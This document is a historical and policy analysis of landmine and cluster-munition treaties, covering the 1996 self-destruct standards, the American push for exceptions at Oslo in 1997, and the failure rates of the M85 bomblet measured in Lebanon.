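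- after 30 days, 118,000 × 10% = 11,800 mines that have not exploded
- after 120 days, 118,000 × 0.1% = 118 mines that still work.

All 11,800 mines could lawfully remain live between day 30 and day 120, because the annex does not limit how many mines can still work during that period. After day 120, at least 11,682 would have to be inert, but deminers would still have to deal with all 11,800.

The true number of mines left on the ground could be higher, because the limits count only activated mines. If 6% never became active, as in the tests of the Gator anti-personnel mine, 7,080 would be left uncounted. Another 11,092 of the remaining 110,920 could fail to self-destruct, for a total of about 18,200 duds, or 15% of the mines dropped.

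The limits would have applied to only about a quarter of the mines used in 1991. The rest were anti-vehicle mines, for which the annex has no figures. The anti-personnel duds that contractors reported in their sector of Kuwait came to 3.7% of all the anti-personnel mines used in the war. That count embarrassed the Pentagon, but it is well within the 1996 standard, though the full rate may have been higher.

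### Nine years to comply

A government that could not meet the limits immediately could declare, when it joined, that it would defer them for mines made before the protocol entered into force. The deferral could last up to nine years from that date. This deadline was an improvement on the "as soon as possible" of 1907, but the conditions during the delay were loose. The government had to minimise its use of the mines "to the extent feasible". Its scatterable anti-personnel mines had to meet either the self-destruction or the self-deactivation standard, and its hand-laid ones had to meet at least the self-deactivation standard when laid outside marked areas.

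If 118,000 scatterable mines had self-destruction but no back-up, 11,800 could fail to self-destruct and stay live indefinitely, a hundred times as many as the full standard allows after 120 days.

New anti-personnel mines had to give a metal detector as strong a signal as eight grams of iron. Governments could again defer compliance for nine years, this time for older plastic mines, which needed an attachment to produce that signal. During the deferral, they could use these mines but could not sell or give them to anyone else.

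The protocol also gave members a right to seek technical help to shorten the delay, but only with relevant technology "other than weapons technology". A self-destruct fuse is presumably weapons technology, so a government that lacked one might have had no right to the help it most needed.

### How consensus produced the standards

The United States wanted these standards more than any other country did, and it had to change the least to meet them. When the United States ratified the CCW in March 1995, the Senate recorded six changes that the president intended to seek in the mine rules. The revised rules were to cover civil wars, require self-destruct devices on all scatterable mines, confine hand-laid anti-personnel mines without safety features to marked and monitored fields, require all mines to be detectable, hold the side that laid mines responsible for them, and set up effective verification.

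The Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Amended Mines Protocol* (1998), a report recommending ratification, counts the first five aims as achieved. That is generous, because the protocol requires scatterable anti-vehicle mines to self-destruct only where feasible and still allows anti-vehicle mines to be undetectable. The committee itself found only limited progress on verification.

The same report credits the United States with inventing the specifications, including the idea of self-deactivation. American mines already met them, so any restriction would fall mainly on other countries. The official American failure rate was one in 10,000, a thousand times lower than the 10% limit. The committee made its recommendation largely because the administration had repeatedly assured it that ratification would not reduce the military's effectiveness.

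The committee thought that poorer countries could afford the standards too, because a badly made battery-powered mine goes dead sooner. This is reasonable for new electrical mines, but it applies much less to an army with large stocks of mechanical mines, which need no battery. That army would have to modify or replace them to use them outside fenced areas.

The negotiations took three sessions. Forty-four member states met in Vienna in September and October 1995 and could not finish the mine rules, but they agreed on a separate protocol banning the use and transfer of laser weapons specifically designed to blind people permanently. Consensus could thus produce a ban when no participant was determined to keep the weapon, but several were determined to keep landmines.

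Talks resumed in Geneva in January 1996, when the conference president, the Swedish diplomat Johan Molander, called military experts to a meeting on the technical questions. He then circulated a revised text on the understanding that it committed nobody. Fifty-one member states took part in the last session, in April and May, and adopted the protocol by consensus on 3 May.

Russia, China, India and Pakistan attended all three sessions, and any of them could have blocked the result. The United Nations record does not attribute particular concessions to particular governments, but the text let a country with many persistent mines lay them by hand in fenced fields indefinitely and defer the other standards for nine years, with no inspections. The protocol would apply in civil wars, but it states that nobody may use it to justify intervening in a member's internal affairs.

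The value of these terms differed by country. According to the Senate committee, China had made or deployed large numbers of undetectable plastic mines, so it benefited from the extra time to modify them. The permission for fenced fields probably mattered most to India and Pakistan, whose armies face each other across long stretches of guarded border. Later in 1996, Russia's ambassador to the United Nations, Sergey Lavrov, praised the agreement as "a careful balance of interests" and called any attempt to revise it "totally unacceptable".

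Only four governments at the negotiations backed wording that called for a comprehensive ban, according to the journalist Wurst in *Closing In On a Landmine Ban*. Decisions required consensus, so even with many more supporters, a ban could have been blocked by a single objection. On the day they adopted the protocol, the same governments issued a declaration that states should work towards the "eventual elimination" of anti-personnel landmines. They could all endorse this goal because the declaration set no date for it.

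### Reaching the countries that would refuse a ban

The main argument for the standards is that they could bind countries that would never accept a ban. A treaty that changes the behaviour of Russia and China a little may save more lives than one that forbids mines to countries that have few or no longer use them. The Senate committee relied on this argument, and even Wurst, who was sympathetic to a ban, gave it some weight and noted that China, Russia and Pakistan had all accepted the revised protocol, including its limits on exports. The protocol forbids members to supply mines to armed groups, or to supply anti-personnel mines to governments outside the protocol unless those governments agree to apply its rules.

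Lavrov added that the big producers would not join a treaty they had not helped to write. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is evidence against this as a general rule, since China and France joined it nearly 25 years after it opened for signature. But mines are injuring people every day, so a delay that long would do a lot of harm.

The committee went further and said that there would be little or no humanitarian problem if the protocol had been "in force and fully observed" for the previous thirty years. This is probably right about mines left over from old wars, but full observance is a large assumption because armies and guerrillas had rarely followed simpler rules.

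### Rules that nobody tests

Opponents objected on practical grounds that the protocol was too complicated for the people who had to apply it. To judge whether a mine is lawful, an officer may need to know its intended target, how far a launcher will throw it, whether a fence is in place, its production date and whether the government has deferred the relevant standard. Under a simple ban, the officer only has to recognise an anti-personnel mine. Complexity also makes violations harder to prove. If a civilian finds a live mine after six months, it may still be legal, because it could be one of the permitted failures or have come from a fenced field.

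The protocol also creates no inspectors and prescribes no method for testing the mines. Members must punish serious violations by their own people, meet each year and consult one another about problems. They report on the steps they have taken to meet the technical requirements. By a statistical rule of thumb, a government would have to check about 3,000 mines after 120 days, and find none still working, to be 95% confident of meeting the limit of one in 1,000. The protocol does not require it to run such a test or show anyone the results. The limits also apply to how the mines are "designed and constructed", so a government could argue that a bad result on the battlefield did not prove a breach.

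Better testing would not have answered a further objection from campaigners, that the standard gave manufacturers a specification for lawful mines. An army could replace its old mines with new ones that had a timer and a battery, and present the purchase as humanitarian progress. The Senate committee saw this as a strength and praised the protocol for "allowing full military use" of short-duration mines, and later American governments pointed to their compliance when they declined to join the ban. Civilians are better off if the new mines replace persistent ones that an army would otherwise have used, but the standard does harm if it gives an army a reason to keep using mines it would have abandoned.

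Countries were also slow to ratify the protocol. By the summer of 1997 only six had done so, while 97 had signed a declaration in Brussels in favour of a comprehensive ban. The two numbers are not directly comparable, because ratifying a treaty takes more work than signing a declaration, but support for a ban had spread beyond the four governments that had earlier backed one.

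## How the ban defeated the exception at Oslo in 1997

Sandoz, the ICRC's director of law and principles, writes in a comment, *Mine ban a fight of "human compassion"*, that nearly half of the 51 states at the last session of the CCW talks, in the spring of 1996, supported a total ban. The talks required consensus, so this support was not enough to adopt one. In September 1997 a conference in Oslo, working under different rules, adopted a total ban, and the United States failed to win an exception for mines that destroy themselves.

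### A conference without a veto

In January 1996, while the CCW talks were still going on, eight governments, including Canada, Austria, Norway and Mexico, began looking for another route. Kirkey's *Washington's response to the Ottawa Land Mines Process* records that the ICRC and the International Campaign to Ban Landmines met with them. That October, Canada held a conference in Ottawa, and its foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, closed it by asking all governments to return before the end of 1997 to sign a ban. *An international ban on anti-personnel mines* (1998), by Maslen and Herby, who both worked for the ICRC and were in its delegation in Oslo, reports that the request surprised the delegates. Only about 50 governments publicly supported a comprehensive ban at the time.

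In December 1996 the UN General Assembly voted 157 to none, with ten abstentions, to urge states to pursue a treaty banning the mines. The United States had introduced the resolution, so its later dispute with the Ottawa group was mostly about exceptions, timing and the choice of forum.

Austria wrote a draft treaty within weeks of Axworthy's speech and revised it twice after meetings in Vienna and Bonn. Ninety-seven states signed a declaration in Brussels in June 1997 that supported a ban and sent the Austrian draft to Oslo for negotiation. Only governments that endorsed the declaration could vote there, though others could attend as observers. If the participants could not reach consensus, a two-thirds majority could decide.

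These rules reversed the advantage that opponents of a ban had in the CCW. There, any one government could make the talks fail, which would leave the weak 1980 protocol in force. In Oslo, the starting text was a total ban, and a government that wanted an exception had to persuade two-thirds of a group that had already endorsed a ban. About 90 states took part, so about 30 could defeat any amendment. In *Stage Three Of The Ottawa Process*, a report on the conference, Velin (1997) writes that African states had enough votes to do this by themselves. Her list of participants includes only 26 of them, but they needed just four or five allies and had many more.

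Jakob Selebi, the South African ambassador who chaired the conference, judged where the majority lay and proceeded without holding any votes. The voting rule still mattered because everyone could estimate how a vote would go. Velin reports that the United States withdrew from the talks rather than force a vote it knew it would lose.

Until the summer of 1997, the United States had only observed the Ottawa process. It preferred the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva, a body of 61 states that works by consensus and was making very little progress on mines. In June the Conference appointed an Australian diplomat to consult on whether it might negotiate about mines. According to Wurst, Syria's delegate had to leave the room for the appointment to pass. On 18 August the White House announced that it would join the Oslo talks. Under the conference rules there, the United States had to endorse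 a comprehensive ban before it could propose exceptions.

Opponents of the treaty thought the forum was rigged. Russia, which sent observers, complained in its closing statement that the text ignored the legitimate interests of states outside the group. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee objected that few delegations included military officers and that campaigners had encouraged small countries to embarrass the United States. Campaigners did have unusual access, since at least four governments included one in their delegations. A conference that lets only supporters of a ban vote will also probably produce a ban. But the treaty binds only the states that join it, so Russia lost no rights by being unable to vote. The participants also disagreed among themselves. Australia, Germany and Spain supported some of the American demands, and Japan wanted a grace period.

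### What the negotiators were willing to change

Delegations tabled at least 57 amendments in Oslo, and the text had already changed a good deal before they arrived.

| Subject | First Austrian draft, late 1996 | Drafts of spring 1997 | Treaty, September 1997 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definition of an anti-personnel mine | "Primarily designed" to be set off by a person | "Primarily" removed, and an exemption added for certain anti-vehicle mines | As in the spring, with a slightly wider description of the exempt devices |
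| Destroying stockpiles | One year, with an optional extra year | Three years | Four years |
| Clearing mines already laid | Five years, with a possible extra two | Ten years in minefields, no deadline elsewhere | Ten years everywhere, with extensions of up to ten years at a time |
| Leaving the treaty | 90 days' notice, if a state's supreme interests are in danger | One year's notice, with no exit during a war | Six months' notice, with no exit during a war |

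Negotiators lengthened the deadlines because governments pointed out that the worst-affected countries could not meet the early ones. Clearing mines can take a poor country decades, and it would have been discouraged from joining a treaty that it would violate from the start. The promise not to lay new mines "under any circumstances" was added in the second draft and never changed. A government can stop laying mines at once, whatever its budget, so negotiators had less reason to allow time for it.

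Members could also keep some mines to train deminers. Italy wanted a specific limit, but the delegates could not agree on one and settled for "the minimum number absolutely necessary". Several governments said this meant one or two thousand, and Germany spoke of "thousands, not tens of thousands". The campaign objected to the lack of a figure.

### One word in the definition

Amended Protocol II covers mines "primarily" designed to be exploded by a person. The ICRC and the campaign feared that a government could keep an anti-personnel mine by claiming that its primary purpose was something else. Stephen Goose, who chaired the steering committee of the American campaign, told Wurst that Britain had already reclassified one of its anti-personnel mines as a "runway denial mine".

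Austria's first draft kept the word "primarily" in the definition of an anti-personnel mine, and opinion at the Vienna meeting in February 1997 was about evenly divided. Over the next few weeks the most active governments came to agree with the campaigners, and Austria deleted the word in March. Sweden and Britain worried about having different definitions in two treaties, and the argument continued in Oslo, but the negotiators did not restore the word.

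The Pentagon objected strongly to the new wording. In July its officials told reporters they had expected it to cover four or five types of landmine, but a legal study had found that it covered 35 weapon systems, including a long-range missile. Much of this seems exaggerated. The treaty defines a mine as a munition designed to be placed under, on or near the ground and exploded by a nearby person or vehicle. That does not describe a missile that explodes on arrival, though it might describe small bombs that land intact and go off when somebody approaches. The Pentagon did not publish its list, so outsiders could not check how many of the 35 systems were of that kind.

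### The technical exception that survived

When Austria deleted "primarily", it added an exemption for anti-vehicle mines with anti-handling devices, which set off a mine when someone tries to lift or disarm it. Because a person triggers such a device, the treaty might otherwise have banned anti-vehicle mines fitted with one. The exemption's wording came from a statement that Germany and more than 20 other delegations had made when they adopted the 1996 protocol. According to Wurst, many governments in the Ottawa group would have left if the treaty had banned anti-vehicle mines.

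Delegates in Oslo argued over how sensitive a mine's anti-handling device could be. According to Goose's account in a Human Rights Watch fact sheet, Britain proposed on 4 September to cover devices that activate when someone tries to tamper with the mine "or otherwise disturb" it. Norway wanted to insert "intentionally". Canada, Belgium, Chile and Zimbabwe, which spoke for the Organization of African Unity, supported Norway, and Britain accepted the change the next day. Supporters reasoned that a mine that explodes when somebody accidentally brushes against it is an anti-personnel mine, whatever its maker calls it. Australia later asked the full conference to record this understanding, and nobody objected.

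Goose was a campaign delegate with an interest in a strict reading, but Maslen and Herby also report that several states argued for a rule protecting innocent acts. The treaty itself, however, does not state the rule explicitly. In the same fact sheet, Human Rights Watch complained that few governments had acknowledged the rule, and listed anti-vehicle mines from more than 20 countries that might break it. Some had tripwires, and others had tilt rods, thin upright poles that fire the mine when something pushes them over, as a person walking through tall grass might do. Governments could have settled many of these cases by testing the fuses, but the treaty does not require them to.

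The American objection to this exemption was reasonable. The treaty allowed an anti-vehicle mine that stayed live for decades and killed anyone who tried to lift it, but banned an anti-personnel mine that would probably blow itself up within hours. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee alleged that Austria had drafted the exemption to protect sales of its own anti-handling device. The committee offered no evidence, and the exemption's origin in the earlier German statement suggests that other countries wanted it too. The voting rule also helped the exemption, because it was already in the draft and its opponents would have needed two-thirds of the participants to remove it.

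### Mines "near" other mines

Nearly all American anti-vehicle mines were packed together with anti-personnel mines, so the treaty would have made the whole package illegal. A canister for the Volcano system held five anti-vehicle mines and one anti-personnel mine. MOPMS, a box that a soldier operates by radio, held 17 anti-vehicle mines and four anti-personnel mines. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the American armed services, said modelling showed that breaching an anti-vehicle minefield took nearly ten times as long when it also contained anti-personnel mines.

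The United States proposed an exception for these mixed systems on the opening day, then tried to get the same result by widening the definition of an anti-handling device. The draft covered devices that were part of the mine, linked or attached to it, or placed under it. American negotiators wanted to add the words "or near", which would have protected three American systems, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Ottawa Landmine Treaty*. The White House's 1997 fact sheet *Landmines and Anti-Tank Munitions* accordingly calls the smaller mines "submunitions, i.e., anti-handling devices" rather than anti-personnel mines.

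The other delegations did not accept this. One negotiator told Velin that it was like "painting the word 'dog' on the side of a cow". A Gator anti-personnel mine is a separate object, and its trip wires can kill someone who does not know that an anti-vehicle mine is nearby. The proposal also did not specify a distance for "near".

The majority on the Senate Foreign Relations Committee opposed the ban but agreed with the critics. It called the argument "indefensible and illogical", because the president's own mine policy, the American export ban and the military's manuals all counted these devices as anti-personnel mines. It thought the negotiators had made headway only when they explained that the mines would destroy themselves. The committee reports that, near the end of the conference, the administration deleted the requirement for self-destruction and self-deactivation from its own proposal.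 The exception in the final American text therefore depended on how the mines were packaged and no longer on any safety feature. A country could have filled a canister with hundreds of persistent, undetectable anti-personnel mines and made them legal by adding one anti-vehicle mine.

### Korea, nine years and the right to leave

The proposal on Korea would have exempted activities in support of a "United Nations Command" where such a command had concluded an armistice, which was true only of the Korean peninsula. This exemption did not depend on a timer either. The United States was keeping about a million persistent mines for use there. President Clinton argued in *Remarks on International Efforts To Eliminate Landmines and an Exchange With Reporters* (1997) that these mines threatened no civilians because they lay in clearly marked areas along a border zone without villages. He said that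 37,000 American troops and their South Korean allies faced a million North Korean soldiers, only 27 miles from Seoul.

This argument was stronger for the border than for the rest of the country. James Hollingsworth, a retired general who had commanded a corps in Korea, warned that war plans also called for scattering thousands of mines south of the border zone, where refugees would be fleeing and allied units would need to move quickly. He called this "a game plan for disaster", whether or not the mines self-destructed. The conference discussed the Korean exception at great length and rejected it.

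The American delegation then focused on delaying the ban. It had arrived demanding that the treaty take effect only after 60 ratifications, including all five permanent members of the UN Security Council and three-quarters of the countries that had historically made and used the mines. This would have given Russia and China a veto over a treaty they had no intention of joining. The conference settled on 40 ratifications by any states. The United States next proposed letting any government postpone the ban on using and stockpiling mines for up to nine years, the same period as in Amended Protocol II. It was willing to make the postponement conditional on standards like those of 1996.

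Maslen and Herby say that delegates discussed a general transition period, but that the United States did not think it would be enough to let it join soon, and the idea was dropped. The Independent reported that negotiators had been discussing two years. The United States might therefore have obtained a short delay if it had been willing to accept one. A nine-year delay was much harder to accept, because any government could have joined, fought a war with anti-personnel mines during that time and remained in full compliance.

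The American position on withdrawal raised a similar difficulty. Most arms treaties let a member leave at a few months' notice if events threaten its supreme interests. The Austrian draft required a year's notice and, if the country was at war when the year ended, kept it bound until the war was over. The United States argued that this infringed a country's right to defend itself. The conference cut the notice period to six months but kept the wartime rule. Mines are most useful to an army when it is under attack, so a treaty that members could leave once attacked would have restrained them mainly in peacetime.

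### Exceptions that other countries wanted

Australia proposed to exempt mines whose effects could be limited exclusively to combatants. Unlike the American proposals, this one addressed the objection that mines go off regardless of who triggers them. It failed partly because delegates believed that no such mine existed or was under development. The exemption was arguably harmless in that case, and it could have encouraged engineers to invent one. But somebody would have had to decide whether a new mine qualified, and manufacturers would have readily claimed that theirs did. The treaty instead banned development as well as use, which no treaty on the laws of war had done before.

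Governments other than the United States also failed to get exceptions. One asked to be allowed to use mines "under exceptional circumstances for its national security". Maslen and Herby do not name it, but it was probably Venezuela, which according to Velin wanted to reserve the right to use mines when its security and territory were seriously threatened. The other participants firmly rejected the request, arguing that any such exception would undermine the whole treaty. Britain, with the Falkland Islands in mind, had asked in Brussels to leave mines in place on land of little economic value, and Spain had wanted permission to make new mines for training, but neither succeeded.

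### The case for exempting mines with timers

The United States first argued that persistent mines had caused the humanitarian crisis. Clinton said that, as far as he knew, American self-destructing mines had not killed or maimed a single civilian. The White House reported that only one in 32,000 tested mines had missed its self-destruct time, by an hour. Jan Egeland, deputy foreign minister of Norway, the host country, partly agreed with the American case. He said he had never encountered an American mine in the affected countries he had visited, according to the Christian Science Monitor's *World's Small Powers Bypass US and UN to Ban Land Mines*. The United States had exported 4.4 million mines between 1969 and 1992, so other visitors may well have found some, but few people in Oslo disputed that mines without timers had done most of the damage.

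The administration also argued that the mines protected soldiers. The Pentagon estimated that without mines or a substitute, American casualties would rise by 15% in the first phase of a war in the Persian Gulf. The increase could reach 30% in north-east Asia and 35% in parts of Europe. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee repeats these figures without explaining how the Pentagon calculated them.

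Some senior officers thought that mines, rather than a ban, endangered American troops. Alfred Gray, a former commandant of the Marine Corps, said in 1993, "We kill more Americans with our mines than we do anybody else." In 1996, 15 retired senior officers, including Norman Schwarzkopf, who had commanded the coalition in the Gulf War, wrote in an open letter that a ban would not undermine the effectiveness or safety of American forces. They were a minority, and even the senators who sympathised with the ban thought most officers probably wanted to keep the weapon.

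Another argument for an exception was that it would help to get rid of persistent mines. South Korea wanted to replace about a million of its own with American artillery mines that destroy themselves after four hours, but the American export ban prevented the sale, so it kept the old ones. South Korea had decided to rely on mines and was not going to sign a ban, so the exchange would clearly have been an improvement.

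### The case against

The ICRC objected mainly that a timer does not protect a person who steps on a mine before the timer runs out. Sandoz made this point in 1996 about the new 30-day limit for scattered mines, and he also expected long-lived mines to remain available for indiscriminate use. The ICRC had reached a similar conclusion about the effect on casualties in its study of the same year. The ICRC still argues that no mine is "safe", and that non-persistent mines are lethal while active and often fail to self-destruct.

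The treaty adopted a mild form of this reasoning. Austria's first draft had justified the ban by calling the mines excessively injurious and indiscriminate. Some governments disliked the implication that they had been breaking the law for years, so Austria removed the sentence. In Oslo, the United States and Britain tried and failed to keep the same idea out of the preamble, which bases the ban partly on the principle "that a distinction must be made between civilians and combatants". Once governments accept that reason for a ban, how long a mine lasts matters much less.

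Campaigners also expected governments to exploit any exception. Before the conference Jody Williams, the campaign's coordinator, said the campaign's main objective was a treaty "without exceptions, reservations or loopholes" and that no government should receive concessions that weakened it. The British runway mine and the American attempt to rename the Gator mines made this fear reasonable. If the United States could keep mines for Korea, India or Finland could claim that its own border was equally dangerous.

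An exception would also have been difficult to police. The treaty lets members send a fact-finding mission to a country they suspect, but it has no permanent inspectors. Under a total ban, a fresh minefield is good evidence of a breach. If mines with timers were legal, the mission would also have to establish whether each type had a timer and a battery, and how often they failed, a rate the Pentagon and GAO could not agree on for American mines. One diplomat thought even the simpler treaty went too far, because governments can easily hide or smuggle mines. This objection would be stronger against a treaty with an exception.

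The Organization of African Unity had committed itself to a total ban before the Ottawa process began, and countries such as Angola and Mozambique were living with mines from recent wars. The mine-affected African states had a further reason to resist an exception for self-destructing mines, which a Pentagon official had described as a type that "few other nations have". The exception would have let the richest armies keep a weapon that poorer ones had to give up. Selebi seems to have had this imbalance in mind when he complained that CNN reported "as if it has one capital" and told journalists to look at what the treaty meant to a hundred other countries.

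### Would concessions have brought in Russia and China?

American officials argued that a ban without the main producers would achieve little. In July 1997 Ralph Earle, of the US arms control agency, told the Conference on Disarmament that more than half of its members had not endorsed the Brussels declaration, and that those countries accounted for at least half of the world's past activity with anti-personnel mines. He argued that only talks that included them could stop the supply.

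Delegates in Oslo did not dispute that the absence of Russia and China mattered. Velin heard them argue in the corridors that neither country would sign any clear ban in the foreseeable future, and that weakening the text enough to satisfy Washington would still not attract them. They were probably right. The American proposals suited a country whose main stock of mines had timers. They offered much less to China, which had large numbers of persistent plastic mines that it would still have had to give up, unless it used the nine-year delay. Concessions would have gained at most one important signature, that of the United States, and perhaps a few from its allies.

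Refusing them also had a drawback. One senior source told Velin that the details of the definition and of the compliance rules had "cut the line to Russia, China and India". The ICRC replied that two major powers had voted against the ban on expanding bullets in 1899, and some states had taken decades to ratify the 1925 protocol against poison gas, yet most countries observed both. Louise Doswald-Beck, who led the ICRC delegation, pointed out that the United States had waited 50 years to join the gas treaty. The ICRC picked examples that had turned out well. They show that a ban can influence countries that reject it at first, but they don't show that the landmine ban would.

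### The last five days

Over the weekend of 13 and 14 September, the United States offered to sign if it got the nine-year delay. On the 16th it asked the conference for another 24 hours to find support, according to RFE/RL (1997). Canada's prime minister, Jean Chrétien, called Bill Clinton late one night to discuss dropping every American demand except a long deferral. The campaign and the strictest governments denounced the idea when they heard of it.

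Diana, Princess of Wales, who had campaigned against mines, died the day before the conference opened. Cornwell (1997) thought the emotion over her death encouraged delegates to refuse exceptions. It may have hardened their resolve, but it cannot have been the original cause of their refusal, because Austria's drafts had contained no exception for self-destructing mines since the previous year.

On 17 September Eric Newsom, who led the American delegation, announced that the United States had found no support for its position, and the delegates approved the draft. Clinton said in Washington that he could not sign. He complained, with some justice, that the treaty explicitly allowed other countries' anti-vehicle mines while it banned the American ones. Axworthy said that the governments in Oslo "were not prepared to pay any price" for American participation. The conference formally adopted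 the treaty by acclamation the next day. According to a newspaper analysis quoted by RFE/RL, the campaigners in Oslo were more relieved that the United States had failed to add loopholes than dismayed that it would stay out.

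## Cluster munitions: a ban with a technical exception

In May 2008 many of the governments that had refused to exempt mines with timers met in Dublin to ban cluster munitions. They again decided that a self-destruct mechanism did not by itself make a weapon lawful, but this time they wrote a technical exception for a small group of weapons, which the treaty defines by their design. Several governments had wanted a maximum failure rate, but the treaty does not set one.

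### From shell to dud

A cluster munition is a shell, rocket or bomb that opens in the air and scatters smaller explosives, called submunitions or bomblets. One Israeli artillery shell, which became central to the dispute, holds 49 of them. The gun crew sets a time fuse so the shell opens 400 to 600 metres above the ground. A powder charge then pushes the bomblets out through the base, and the shell's spin throws them over a circle up to 200 metres across. Each bomblet weighs about 300 grams. When it explodes, it drives a jet of copper down through armour and throws out steel fragments that can kill people 10 metres away.

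Larger weapons cover more ground. Twelve rockets from one American launcher deliver 7,728 submunitions, according to *A Guide to Cluster Munitions* (2009), a handbook from the Geneva International Centre for Humanitarian Demining. Armies value this wide coverage because it lets them hit airfields, tank columns and moving targets with few shots.

A bomblet should explode when it lands, but it can fail if soft ground or vegetation cushions the impact, or if the ribbon that steadies its fall catches in a tree. In some duds the striker ends up resting against the detonator, so a slight movement may set them off. Such a dud behaves much like an anti-personnel mine, though it wasn't designed as one. Duds are small and lie on the surface, where children find them. In Kosovo in 2001, the ICRC found that bomblet victims were 4.9 times as likely to be under 14 as victims of anti-personnel mines.

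Soldiers want bomblets to explode immediately, so better reliability helps both soldiers and civilians. This made an engineering solution more plausible than it had been for mines.

### The claim of 1%

The leading candidate was the M85, a bomblet that Israel Military Industries developed because older American types failed so often. If the M85 doesn't explode on impact, a slow-burning fuse should set it off a few seconds later. The manufacturer and several governments that had it in their stockpiles said it failed less than 1% of the time. British commanders assumed a failure rate of 0.74% when they fired about 103,000 M85s in southern Iraq in 2003. A Norwegian bomb-disposal expert who worked there recalled finding two to four duds for each shell, or 4 to 8% of its bomblets, but nobody kept systematic records.

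The claim mattered more after Israel's war with Hezbollah in summer 2006. Israel fired up to four million submunitions into southern Lebanon, most of them in the last three days. Docherty (2009), who lobbied for a ban during the negotiations, reports in *Breaking New Ground* that UN officials estimated a million duds remained, a figure deminers later halved. That November, the CCW's members could not agree to negotiate a protocol on cluster munitions. Norway then started talks outside the CCW, as Canada had done for mines. In February 2007, 46 states promised to conclude a treaty by the end of 2008 banning cluster munitions "that cause unacceptable harm to civilians".

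Governments still had to decide which cluster munitions those were. Britain circulated a draft that would have banned submunitions only if they lacked a fail-safe mechanism. Others wanted to ban submunitions that failed more than 1% of the time. The M85 would have been legal under the British draft, and also under the 1% limit if it failed as rarely in war as it did in tests.

### Eight shells in Lebanon

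In *M85*, King, Dullum and Østern (2007) checked those results against evidence from the battlefield. King was a former British bomb-disposal officer, Dullum was chief scientist at Norway's defence research establishment, and Østern worked for Norwegian People's Aid, which published the study.

The researchers identified 107 places in southern Lebanon where Israel had used either the M85 or a nearly identical bomblet without self-destruction. They confirmed the M85 at 19 of these and examined six in detail. At four, a trained team cleared the surface and searched below it. The researchers estimated how many bomblets had fallen by counting the empty shells and shell parts nearby and multiplying by 49, the number in each shell. They left out shells that had opened too low or not at all, because those failures were weak evidence about the bomblet itself. The evidence was good enough to calculate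 a dud rate at three sites.

| Site | Shells that opened normally | Bomblets | Duds | Dud rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBU 804, near Aytarun | 4 at most | 196 | 19 | 9.6% |
| CBU 805, near Aytarun | 3 | 147 | 17 | 11.5% |
| CBU 601 Alpha, Bafliyah | 1 | 49 | 6 | 12.2% |
| All three | 8 | 392 | 42 | 10.7% |

The sample is small, at eight shells, and it isn't random, because the clearance authorities had listed these places after somebody found duds there. If the M85 failed 1% of the time, about six shells in ten would leave no duds, and the places where they opened would probably not have been in the sample. The study acknowledges this bias and gives no average for the whole war. At another site, a clearance organisation estimated a failure rate of 1.5 to 3% after only a brief search, but expected a full search to find more duds.

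The bias probably makes 10% too high as an average, but it cannot easily reconcile the findings with a 1% failure rate. At that rate, eight shells should have left about four duds instead of 42. At another site, the team found at least 20 duds in an area 50 metres square. At a 1% failure rate, about 40 shells would have had to hit that spot to leave so many duds, and the ground showed no sign of such heavy bombardment. Conditions had also favoured a low failure rate, since professional crews fired well-kept shells onto mostly hard ground in good weather.

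Norway's foreign ministry paid for the study while leading the campaign for a treaty. But Norway had M85s in its own stockpile, and in 2004 it had announced a national limit of 1%, applying in any climate and on any terrain. The findings contradicted Norway's earlier confidence in the weapon.

### Why a second fuse helped so little

Norway's tests had produced a much better result. In 2006 its forces fired shells containing 9,408 M85s onto flat, hard gravel and found 104 duds, or 1.11%. This surface suited the impact fuse so well that the self-destruct fuse came into play in only 35 bomblets, and it worked in 26 of them. Without the self-destruct fuse, the dud rate would have been 1.38%.

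A single fault can disable both fuses. A ribbon, a locking pin and a sliding part must all move correctly before the bomblet arms, and the self-destruct fuse starts to burn only at the end of that sequence. Both fuses also use the same detonator. Of the 104 duds in the Norwegian tests, 95 had never armed, so even a perfect self-destruct fuse would have left a failure rate of just over 1%. In Lebanon, about half of the duds from normally opened shells had armed, so both fuses had failed.

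Some manufacturers and governments preferred to count only armed duds, which they called "hazardous". By this measure, Israel Military Industries gave the M85 a rate of 0.06%. In May 2007, Germany proposed a CCW protocol with a 1% limit on such duds. A weapon could meet that limit even if 10% of its submunitions were duds, as long as only one in ten of those duds had armed.

Norwegian researchers tested whether unarmed duds were safe by tumbling 133 of them in cement mixers for up to half an hour each, to imitate rough handling or transport. They expected no explosions. Thirty-two duds exploded, including 18 M85s, and each explosion destroyed the mixer. Few civilians handle duds that roughly, but scrap collectors do carry them in vehicles. The result is a good reason to count every dud, armed or not.

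### Five conditions, all of them required

The Convention on Cluster Munitions, adopted in Dublin on 30 May 2008, bans the use, production, transfer and stockpiling of these weapons. It does not apply to mines, so a bomb that scatters mines comes under the mine treaties. Under the technical exception in Article 2(2)(c), a munition is not a cluster munition if it has five characteristics, which are required "in order to avoid indiscriminate area effects and the risks posed by unexploded submunitions". The treaty does not specify which characteristic serves which purpose, so the middle column of the table gives the likely reasons.

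| Condition | Likely reason | Shell with M85s |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than ten explosive submunitions | Limits both the area under attack and the number of duds | 49 |
| Each submunition weighs more than 4 kilograms | Excludes small bomblets that people overlook or pick up | 0.29 kilograms |
| Each can, by design, detect and engage a single target object | Prevents blind explosions across an area | No sensor |
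| Each has an electronic self-destruction mechanism | Reduces the number of duds | A burning fuse |
| Each has an electronic self-deactivating feature | Makes the remaining duds less likely to fire | None |

A munition must meet all five conditions to qualify for the exception. The M85 shell fails every one. It fails the condition on self-destruction because its fuse is not electronic. Electronic fuses have fewer moving parts, and a factory can check each circuit, whereas testing a mechanical fuse uses it up.

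The exception was meant for sensor-fused weapons, which attack individual vehicles. Two examples, the German SMArt shell and the Franco-Swedish BONUS, each carry two submunitions. After release, a submunition scans the ground with infrared or radar sensors and fires only if it finds something that resembles a target. Otherwise it should destroy itself at a set height. If that fails, its battery soon runs down, as a Gator mine's does.

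A weapon with sensors can still be banned. The American CBU-97 also searches for vehicles and has both self-destruction and self-deactivation, but the treaty bans it because it carries 40 submunitions, as the EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium notes. France withdrew its Ogre shell, which held 63 self-destructing bomblets of 244 grams each, in connection with signing the treaty, according to *Unacceptable Harm* (Borrie, 2009).

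### Why a design and not a failure rate

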